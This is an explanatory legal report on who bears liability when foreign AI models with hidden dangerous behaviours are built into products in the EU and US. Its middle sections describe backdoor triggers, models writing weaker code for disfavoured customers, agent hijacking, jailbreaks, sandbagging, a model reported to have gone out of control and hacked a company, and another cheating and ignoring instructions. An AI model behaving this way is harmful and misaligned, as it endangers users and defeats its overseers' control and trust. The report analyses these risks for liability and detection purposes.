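# Importer liability for foreign AI models with undisclosed dangerous behaviours

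## What an importer is, and what it means to import an AI model

Importer liability is the part of product law that holds a company responsible for goods someone else made in another country. The rules developed around physical goods, but companies now also build products on foreign AI models. For example, a firm in Rotterdam or Chicago might put a model trained by an organisation on another continent into an app or device and sell that product at home. If the model proves dangerous, the firm has to face its own courts and regulators. The organisation that trained the model may have no office, staff or property in the country, so a local judgment against it may be hard to enforce.

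In this report, the *developer* is the organisation that trained the model, and an *integrator* is a company that builds someone else's model into its own product or service. A *foreign* model comes from a developer outside the relevant jurisdiction, so American and Chinese models are both foreign to a European integrator. An *undisclosed dangerous behaviour* is a harmful tendency that the model's documentation does not mention. Somebody may have planted it, the model may have learned it by accident, or the developer may have left it unchecked. Some of these behaviours appear only in response to a *trigger*, which is a particular input or circumstance.

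### Why the importer answers for the maker

In EU product law, the *importer* is whoever first puts a product from outside the EU on the EU market. Lawyers call this first supply in the course of business, paid or free, *placing on the market*. The guide *Importer*, from Sweden's electrical safety authority, Elsäkerhetsverket, explains that a company that buys the same goods from a supplier in another EU country is only a *distributor*.

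The reason for singling out importers goes back to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive relating to the approximation of the laws* (1976), the draft of Europe's first common law on defective products. The Commission wrote that injured people who have to sue in a non-member country usually meet "insurmountable difficulties", so the importer should be liable as if it were the producer, even when the real producer is known. The Commission saw no such need within the Community, because a convention on jurisdiction already let victims sue a producer from another member state, often in their own courts, and enforce the judgment where the producer was based.

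The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 law that came out of the Commission's draft, keeps to that argument. It extends liability to importers so that victims have "an enforceable claim for compensation" when the manufacturer is outside the Union. It also covers authorised representatives, people in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed to handle certain legal tasks. If the EU has neither an importer nor a representative, a firm that only stores and ships the goods can be liable. Distributors come last, and are liable only if they fail to promptly name a responsible business in the EU.

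Regulators, like victims, need someone they can reach in their own country. For many products, Article 4 of the EU's market surveillance regulation requires a responsible business established in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines for Economic Operators* (2024) describe its aim as making the work of market surveillance and border authorities easier. American regulators came to a similar view. Consumer goods entered the United States through more than 300 ports, according to a policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), and inspecting everything on arrival would have seriously delayed trade, so the law requires importers, among others, to certify their products. Another approach is to make the foreign manufacturer appoint a local representative. A 2013 bill in Congress would have required certain foreign manufacturers to keep an agent in the United States who could accept legal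 papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and International Trade* (2013).

Being easy to find and sue would be a weak reason on its own for making an importer pay for somebody else's mistake. An importer also chooses its supplier and, the Commission argued in 1976, can protect itself through the purchase contract. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gave a closely related reason in its 1970s import policy, which said that an importer can influence the foreign manufacturer and monitor the safety of its imports.

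The Commission's draft treated ordinary dealers more leniently than importers, because dealers pass goods on unchanged and so cannot affect their quality, and because requiring every dealer to insure against claims would raise prices sharply for little extra protection. Most importers also pass goods on unchanged, so the case for their liability has to rest on claimants being able to reach them and on the terms they can negotiate with the supplier, rather than on control over how the product was made. With AI models, there is often no such negotiation. A company that downloads a free model can choose a different one, but it may have signed nothing with the developer and has no payment to withhold.

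### Three kinds of duty

"Liability" in everyday use covers several obligations that differ in who can enforce them and what they have to show.

Importers owe some duties to regulators, and a company can breach these without anyone getting hurt. The European Union's *General product compliance* requires an importer to verify before sale that the manufacturer has drawn up the technical documentation and labelled the product so that authorities can trace it, and that the importer's own name and address are on the product, its packaging or its papers. The Dutch government's guide *Product safety for importers* adds that the importer must keep a register of complaints and how it handled them, and keep records for at least ten years. After sale, the importer must report hazards and act on them. *Withdrawal* stops further supply, and *recall* takes back or disables what users already have.

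*Strict liability* is liability to the injured person. Under the 2024 directive, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the defendant was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Commission defended strict liability in 1976 partly on economic grounds, arguing that a producer can include the cost of claims or insurance in its prices, which spreads the loss among all buyers of the sound products instead of leaving it with one victim.

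A company can also be liable to the injured person for carelessness, which lawyers call fault or negligence. These claims, however, depend on the company's conduct, specifically whether it did its *due diligence*, the checks a careful company makes before relying on a supplier's product. The 2024 directive leaves such claims under national law untouched, but they are hard to win. The Commission observed that an individual normally has no access to a large manufacturer's production process, and that even a rule that presumes fault until the producer disproves it helps little, because many defects escape detection "in spite of every precaution" and the producer can prove this.

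That last observation applies closely to hidden behaviours in AI models. An integrator that ran sensible tests and found nothing can use them to defend itself against a claim of carelessness, and perhaps to satisfy a regulator who asks about its checks before sale. The tests won't defeat a strict liability claim unless the law provides a *development-risk defence*, which applies when the state of knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1976 the Commission opposed this defence because it would make consumers bear the risk of unknown defects.

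### How a foreign model arrives

Companies must build an AI model into a product before households can use it. A *general-purpose AI model* can do many different tasks and can go into many products. An *AI system* is a working product or service that runs on one or more models. An importer may bring in either a model or a system.

The familiar case is a finished product sold under a foreign brand, such as a speaker or a robot with the model already inside. The importer, in the ordinary sense, is the person in the EU who first sells it there. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also covers this case because it defines an importer as someone in the EU who places on the market an AI *system* bearing the name or trademark of a person established outside the EU.

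A model can also be supplied as a remote service. The weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information, stay on the developer's servers, and the integrator's product sends requests over the internet and receives answers. No goods change hands, though there is usually a contract. Because the developer still controls the model, it can fix or introduce a fault for every customer at once. The 2024 directive covers this arrangement because it counts software as a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service.

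An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The weights do not go through customs, and they have no shipping papers and often no invoice. The integrator can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on its own data, and then rename it. The developer can then neither see nor correct that copy. The developer may also fall outside the liability rules. Under the EU's product liability directive, if a manufacturer builds free and open-source software from outside any commercial activity into a commercial product, the manufacturer can be liable for defects in that software but its author cannot. It is much less clear whether a large AI company's free release of weights counts as non-commercial, because the directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge.

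The word "importer" covers fewer companies than one might expect, because a company that imports a foreign model in the everyday sense is often, in law, the maker of the product around it. Under the directive, anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a product counts as its manufacturer. The Commission had mail-order firms in mind when it proposed that rule in 1976, but it also fits an integrator that sells a foreign model under its own label. The AI Act similarly defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. An organisation that only uses a system in its professional activity is a *deployer*. A table of the Act's roles from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, also includes the "downstream provider", who builds a model into an AI system, whether the model is their own or another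 company's.

### Who uses Chinese models in the United States

Two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, spent seven months of 2026 examining how common the download route is and published a joint report on 20 November. They obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

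Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and had put 25 model families into more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It could drop most of them almost immediately, but replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

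Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so the contractual protection that the Commission counted on in 1976 was absent. The models would not have appeared in spending records either.

The clearest case of renaming is Composer 2, Anysphere's flagship model. Anysphere built it on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. Customers could not tell from the label whose training had shaped the product, and the public learned of the Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it. The committees' chairmen warn that a model can keep its original behaviour as it passes through several products in this way, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in that behaviour.

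The chairmen, both Republicans, want restrictions, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work. They announced their findings in a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". Chinese industry experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven. The figures on use are more reliable than the argument around them because they come from the companies' own answers. The committees call the three firms "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation there that any of the firms broke the law.

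The committees report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because a researcher's experiment counts as much as a product with a million users. Still, the figure is consistent with Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a university policy brief with no stake in the inquiry, which had already called Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global AI competition. In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accepted that companies may choose these models for capability, lower cost and customisation.

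### A heater in the night

The following invented case will be used to test each body of law. A Dutch company sells a home assistant under its own brand. Residents talk to it, and it controls their lights, locks and heating. It runs on an open-weight model that the company downloaded from a developer based outside the EU. The developer has no office in the EU and no contract with the company. The model's documentation describes nothing unusual, but when a resident uses a rare phrase, the model runs a bedroom heater at full power all night. The heater burns a resident. The company had tested the assistant before launch, but nobody thought to try the phrase.

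All three kinds of duty apply. A regulator will ask what the company checked before sale, and how fast it acted on the thousands of assistants still in people's homes once it learned of the burn. In strict liability, the resident has to prove the burn, the defect and the link between them. The company's good intentions do not matter there, but they matter a great deal in a claim of carelessness, where the dispute will be over which tests a careful company would have run on a model it did not train.

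Changing one fact at a time moves the responsibility around.

If the Dutch company buys the assistant ready-made from a manufacturer outside the EU and sells it under that manufacturer's name, it is an importer in the classic sense. It has a supplier, a contract and a right to ask for documents, but it may never get to examine the model. If a German wholesaler had brought the devices into the EU first, the wholesaler would be the importer and the Dutch company would be a distributor.

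**The fine-tuned model.** The Dutch company trains the model further on recordings of Dutch households before launch. Under the 2024 directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it can be liable as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's intended functions, its compliance with safety requirements or its risk profile. The modifier is not liable if it can prove that the damage relates to a part it did not affect. This is easy to imagine for a replaced thermostat, but fine-tuning can change numbers on which all of a model's behaviour depends, so the company may struggle to show that the model already reacted to the phrase before the further training.

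The developer's licence forbids use in the EU, but the Dutch company downloads the model anyway. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The developer will argue that it did not place the model on that market, because its licence forbids use there. If that argument succeeds, no one upstream of the Dutch company has duties under the Act for the model in its product.

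## Hidden behaviours found in foreign models

Somebody might have deliberately trained the Dutch heater's model to run the heater when the rare phrase appears in its input. Security researchers call a planted trigger of this kind, together with the behaviour it brings out, a *backdoor*. The model might instead have learned the link by accident, from its training data or as a side effect of training meant to shape its politics. Or the phrase may have no special effect, and the model may carry out any heating command, however dangerous, because the developer released it with weak safeguards and without publishing test results that would have warned a buyer.

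Strict liability for the resident's burn does not depend on whether the behaviour was planted, learned by accident or the result of missing safeguards. The origin matters more in disputes about who knew of the behaviour. A developer that planted it will struggle to argue that nobody could have known, and its silence looks like deceit. If the model learned the behaviour by accident, possibly nobody knew, which is the situation the development-risk defence was meant for. An integrator can't easily claim ignorance of missing safeguards, because fairly ordinary testing finds them.

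A court would rarely know how a hidden behaviour originated. Researchers can observe what a model does, but the same behaviour can have very different causes, and most published evidence does not establish the cause.

### Code that changes with the customer

The best-documented cases concern models that introduce weaknesses into the software they write. An integrator can import this fault without noticing, either by selling a coding tool or by using one to write its own product. Running the model on the integrator's own servers does not protect it, because the weakness is in the code the model produces.

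The earliest of three main tests is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the tasks, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time without a description, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

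The 30,250 requests were divided among 121 descriptions, so each was tested only 250 times, and the Tibet figure rests on 68 faulty answers. About six descriptions would also pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, unless the researchers corrected for that. The pattern is more persuasive than any single number, because mentions of Tibet, of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

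Another AI model graded the answers. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. The 9 percent error rate is about as large as the effect, but errors spread evenly across all the descriptions would obscure a difference rather than create one.

When asked for a complete web app for a Uyghur group, R1 produced one with a sign-up form and an admin panel but no working login control, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Apps for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the answer.

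For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the American defence contractor Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt described the customer as a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. DeepSeek's score rose by 20 percent and MiniMax's by 5 percent, while Kimi's stayed flat and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

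These percentages describe changes in an aggregate score, not in the share of programs that an attacker could break into, so the 130 percent isn't comparable with CrowdStrike's figures. The sample is also small. In a technical appendix, Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs across all its experiments, but it could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. Across five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions, that averages less than one scored run per combination, although the team repeated key tests up to 15 times. A rise of 5 percent could easily be noise with so few runs, though the result for Qwen3-Coder is harder to dismiss.

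Booz Allen had a good idea for separating political bias from a general reluctance to help American agencies. It wrote paired requests, such as one for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and one for the same tool aimed at Russian hackers. It reports that the Chinese models always refused the China version and always accepted the Russia version. That is hard to reconcile with its own chart of refusals on China-related government tasks, where no model averages above 80 percent. Booz Allen also has a stake in the matter, since it calls for a ban on untrusted models in government and critical infrastructure and, in the same document, promotes its own ability to test models.

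Hirundo ran the most tightly controlled of the three tests, but it sells the treatment it was testing, which removes political alignment from Chinese models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company compared a compact version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder before and after treatment. The model was always asked to build a web service where users log in and store a private secret, and only the phrase naming the customer changed. Hirundo built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones, then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark. A flaw counted only if an attack succeeded, which is a stricter standard than grading code by reading it.

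*Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) reports tests by Hirundo in which 70 percent of the apps built for a US defence contractor were hackable, compared with 59 percent of those built for a Chinese one. Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor, so the gap is about 21 apps, or a 19 percent higher chance of a hackable app. Hirundo also found that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt included a security instruction, the American contractor's apps were still 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though Hirundo built only 70 apps per prompt for this comparison.

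Uren draws attention to the baseline, since a model that fails more than 50 percent of the time even at its best needs other checks whoever the customer is. For an integrator accused of carelessness, the baseline may matter more than the political gap, because a company that ships such code unreviewed could have discovered the problem in an afternoon.

After treatment the gaps disappeared, but the code remained poor for everyone. Hirundo compared the original model only with the treated one, so the experiment does not show whether an American model of similar size would also favour some customers. Hirundo's claim to be the first to trace the behaviour to the model's weights is overstated, because CrowdStrike had already run the raw DeepSeek weights without an app or remote service that could have altered the answers.

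### Intent, replication and models from elsewhere

None of the three teams found evidence that the behaviour was deliberate. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to satisfy Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The model may then have come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative and behaved badly in unrelated work as a result. Researchers call this spillover *emergent misalignment*. Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor and writes that it has no proof of intent. Luria nevertheless presents both earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors, which is more than either found.

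The test results are some evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur would presumably want a flaw that turns up reliably, and these teams measured a shift in how often ordinary mistakes occur. But ordinary mistakes would also hide sabotage very well. Test results cannot settle this, and a claimant who wanted to prove that a developer planted a flaw would need training records or a witness.

Three teams found a shift in the same direction, two of them in Qwen3-Coder. However, none repeated another's experiment exactly, and their methods are related. Booz Allen's short prompts used the same wording as CrowdStrike's, and Hirundo took its football fan club from Booz Allen. Any weakness in that shared design would affect all three. The size of the effect is still uncertain and clearly varies by model, since Kimi K2.5 showed none.

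The evidence on models from other countries is thin. Claude is the only American model with a published result on how changing the customer affects its code, which became safer. CrowdStrike gives baseline rates for two Western models but not how much the political phrases changed them, and says other models may have trigger words of their own. The 2025 paper that named emergent misalignment reported the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as in a Qwen model.

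Dangerous behaviour more broadly is not limited to Chinese models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI model went out of control and hacked into the American company Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself. A European integrator that checks its Chinese models but trusts its American ones without checking them has misjudged the risk.

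Accidental behaviours need not involve politics, either. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported on GLM-5.3, the Chinese developer Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. The model repeatedly ignored instructions in controlled tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, suggests the same weakness. If a model controls locks and heating, its failure to follow instructions is a more immediate worry than how it answers questions about Tibet.

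### Safeguards that the developer did not report

Government evaluators have mostly looked at safeguards and capabilities. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does these evaluations. In its first large comparison, in 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

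CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful to an integrator, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as an integrator would. A buyer relying on Z.ai's figures would have learned nothing about safeguards, cyber capability or *agent hijacking* (attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads while it works), because Z.ai had published no results for them.

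CAISI placed attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office, and none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The model resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones. This is the test closest to the case of the Dutch home assistant, which might read a calendar invitation containing an instruction to unlock the front door.

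The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits with no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

The comparison somewhat favours the American models, because CAISI tested them with the extra filters that their developers run around the model, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards Z.ai had trained into its weights. The results fairly reflect what a customer gets from each, since a downloaded model arrives without filters, but they are a weaker measure of how carefully each developer trained its model. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether. The House Committee on Homeland Security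 and the Select Committee on China put the cost of doing so for Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

CAISI went on to assess GLM-5.3 in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for the rival developer Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards against misuse.

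AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests and also rated GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. On narrow tasks, its results were similar to those of the same American model that CAISI had named. This supports CAISI's estimate of capability, but the findings on safeguards still come from CAISI alone. Other recent evaluations are narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking skill, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in Booz Allen's test, about eight months behind the frontier in general capability.

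CAISI draws no conclusion about why Z.ai's safeguards are weaker in some areas, and it did not search for planted triggers when it assessed GLM-5.2. An integrator that cites a government evaluation to prove its own care should know that good scores on hijacking and refusals are no evidence of whether a rare phrase would make the model operate a heater dangerously.

Chinese evaluators have found problems too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so a foreign buyer usually can't tell which model had which fault.

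### What a buyer can detect

Behavioural testing, which means giving the model inputs and examining its outputs, produced all the findings above. It works with any model, including one the buyer can reach only as a remote service, but it fails easily. According to Booz Allen, most companies run each prompt once in acceptance tests, and a single run reveals almost nothing about a behaviour that shifts an average. In Hirundo's experiment, an app for the favoured customer was hackable 59 percent of the time, so a tester who built one app for each customer would often have seen no difference, or even found the favoured customer's app less secure. The buyer has to repeat each test, and smaller effects take more repetitions to detect.

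Detection also depends on how the output is checked. Booz Allen found that the flawed code passed standard code review and that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws, which only security testing revealed.

A buyer can learn more from a model that exposes its reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Three of the five models Booz Allen tested did so. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against helping with military systems, considered refusing, and then wrote the code anyway, with more flaws than usual and references to six software components that do not exist. The answer alone did not show that the model had considered refusing. Booz Allen regards this reasoning as the most important evidence for catching such behaviour, but the other two models, Claude and Qwen3-Coder, did not expose it fully.

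A harder limit is that the tester must guess what to vary. All three teams looked for political triggers in Chinese models, and CrowdStrike admits that these were to some extent easy to anticipate. No one would guess the phrase that sets off the Dutch heater. Even a tester who guesses the right topic can miss the behaviour by testing in the wrong language. CAISI found another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a company that tested it only in English would have found little censorship.

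In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner for planted triggers in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It tries to recover traces of the planted training examples from the model, then checks whether candidate phrases produce unusual internal activity. Microsoft reported few false alarms in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest open-weight models. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company that rents a model as a remote service cannot use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A heater command might fit that description, but a modest rise in the rate of coding errors would not. A behaviour learned by accident may have no planted examples to recover.

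Blind audits give some idea of how well skilled people can find hidden behaviours. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions. An integrator that downloads an open-weight model falls between these two cases, since it has the weights but seldom the training data. The exercise did not measure how often auditors raise false alarms, because the teams had no clean model to examine.

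A later exercise did include clean models, and the auditors did worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. A buyer would face something similar with a coding model that works less well for certain customers. A second team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the clean ones. The most promising technique was to train each model further and see whether its performance jumped, but this produced false alarms because clean models sometimes improved too.

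In theory, some planted behaviours can be made infeasible for any buyer to detect.

A company might therefore prefer to change the model rather than search it for hidden behaviours, as Hirundo proposes. Hirundo's treatment closed the gaps it had measured, and the treated model built working apps as often as the original on ten other coding tasks. The company would still have no assurance about behaviours that nobody measured. Altering the weights in this way, like fine-tuning, could also count as a substantial modification, which may change the company's legal position.

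## Who holds the importer's duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for importers are mostly checks of another company's paperwork, and none requires an importer to test a model for hidden behaviours. These duties cover only some AI systems, and none applies before December 2027. When a company downloads a model and builds it into its own product, nobody is the model's importer under the Act. The duties fall on the model's provider instead, and the European Commission sometimes treats the downloading company as that provider.

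The duties of importers and distributors, set out in Articles 23 and 24, apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and border control. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside body's approval under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices.

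### What an importer has to check

Before placing a high-risk system on the market, an importer must verify four things, according to *Article 23* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the law. First, the provider must have carried out the conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Some providers may do this themselves, while others need an approved outside organisation (a notified body). Second, the provider must have drawn up technical documentation. Third, the system must carry the CE mark and come with instructions and a declaration of conformity, in which the provider takes responsibility for compliance. Fourth, the provider must have appointed an authorised representative in the EU.

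Article 23 requires importers to "ensure" that the system complies by verifying those four points. Although "ensure" sounds like a guarantee of the system itself, an importer that has verified them can argue that it met this duty even if the system turns out to be dangerous.

An importer that has "sufficient reason to consider" a system non-compliant, or reason to think that the system or its documents have been falsified, may not sell it until the problem is fixed. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the importer must also inform the provider, the representative and the national market surveillance authorities. As under general product law, the importer must show its name and address and ensure that storage and transport do not damage the system, though the storage and transport duty has little relevance to software.

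The importer must keep copies of the instructions, the declaration and any certificate from the notified body for ten years. On request, it must give the authorities whatever they need to confirm that the system complies, including access to the technical documentation, and it must cooperate with any action they take.

A distributor has less to check before sale than an importer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 24 Obligations of Distributors*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the CE mark, the declaration, the instructions, and the provider's and importer's contact details. The distributor must also verify that the provider has a quality management system, a check that Article 23 does not require of the importer. If the distributor discovers a risk before sale, it has to tell the provider or importer, but not the authorities. After sale, the distributor's duty is more explicit than the importer's.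 Article 24 requires the distributor to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, or make sure another company does, and Article 23 has no matching paragraph.

### A behaviour missing from the documents

Suppose the Dutch home assistant were a high-risk system and arrived ready-made from a manufacturer outside the EU. The manufacturer does not know about the phrase that sets off the heater. It has tested the device, recorded the results, completed the conformity assessment and appointed a representative. The device burns a resident even though it passed all four of the importer's checks.

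A more suspicious importer would learn little more from the same documents. Article 23 requires it to verify that the technical documentation exists, but not to repeat the tests described there. The instructions must warn of known risks, but a provider cannot warn of a behaviour it has not found. A notified body may examine the system more closely, but it too depends heavily on the provider's account of what the system does. That account may be second-hand if the provider bought the model from somebody else.

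The ban on selling a system that the importer has reason to doubt is more useful, because the reason can come from outside the documents. If a security firm published tests showing that the model misused heaters, an importer that knew of the tests could hardly keep selling the device just because its papers were in order. The law is somewhat stricter here with importers than with distributors. A distributor's duty to stop depends on "the information in its possession", but Article 23, which covers importers, contains no such limit. A regulator could argue that an importer should have noticed well-publicised findings, but the article doesn't explicitly require importers to look for them.

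The rule on falsified documents is of limited help with undisclosed behaviours. It would apply to a forged certificate or invented test results. It might also apply if a developer knew of a dangerous behaviour and deleted it from the file, although a court would have to decide whether an omission counts as falsification. It would not apply if the file omitted a behaviour nobody had discovered, because that file is incomplete but not falsified.

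### Models have providers but no importers

The Act's definition of an importer, in Article 3(6), covers only AI systems that bear a foreign name. The Dutch company is not an importer when it downloads a set of weights, because it has brought in a model, not a system. It does not become one by building the model into an assistant, because that system bears a Dutch name. Nor is it the model's deployer. The law firm Freshfields points out that this role covers organisations that use AI systems but not those that use general-purpose models.

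The Act regulates the model's provider. Companies rely on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to identify the provider in a long supply chain. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A developer that uploads its model to an online repository is the provider, and the company that runs the repository is not. The upload places the model on the EU market if people there can download it. An integrator that builds the model into an assistant becomes the provider of the assistant, while the developer remains responsible for the model.

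According to the Commission, a developer that supplies its model only outside the EU is still the model's provider if an integrator puts the model into a product and sells the product in the EU. The model counts as placed on the EU market at the time of that sale. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's use in systems intended for the EU, the integrator becomes the provider of both the model and the system.

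In the variant of the Dutch case where the licence forbids use in the EU, the developer escapes the duties and they pass to the Dutch company. The company would have to document a training process it never saw, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It could hardly do any of this without help from the developer that had forbidden the use. If a company becomes a provider by modifying a model, the guidelines limit its duties to the changes it made, but they set no such limit for an integrator that has changed nothing.

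Some existing licences exclude the EU. The Chinese company Tencent has released models in its Hunyuan family under a licence that excludes the EU from its permitted territory. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family withholds rights from people living in the EU and companies based there, but lets people in the EU use products that contain the models. Tencent's wording is close to what the guidelines require, but Meta's probably falls short, because a company in Chicago could still build the model into a product and sell it in Rotterdam, in which case Meta would remain the provider.

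The exception is less certain to apply when a licence excludes the EU but the repository lets anyone there download the files. The guidelines mention the exception when discussing models supplied outside the EU market, and a regulator could say that an open download page supplies them inside it. A developer that wanted to be sure of excluding the EU would also block downloads from there.

These rules can still apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) therefore warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act.

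### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

An integrator can also become a model's provider by modifying it. Under the Commission's test, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*, meaning the large-scale risk that the most advanced models can pose. As a rough guide, the Commission sets the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

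The guidelines measure that computing power in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps of training. For many language models the total is about 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Suppose the Dutch company's model has 8 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The original training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is about 5.8 × 10²³. If the company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of household recordings, it uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and would need 120,000 times as much to reach the one-third threshold.

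An integrator often cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold is then a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The Dutch company would still be about 7,000 times below the lower threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

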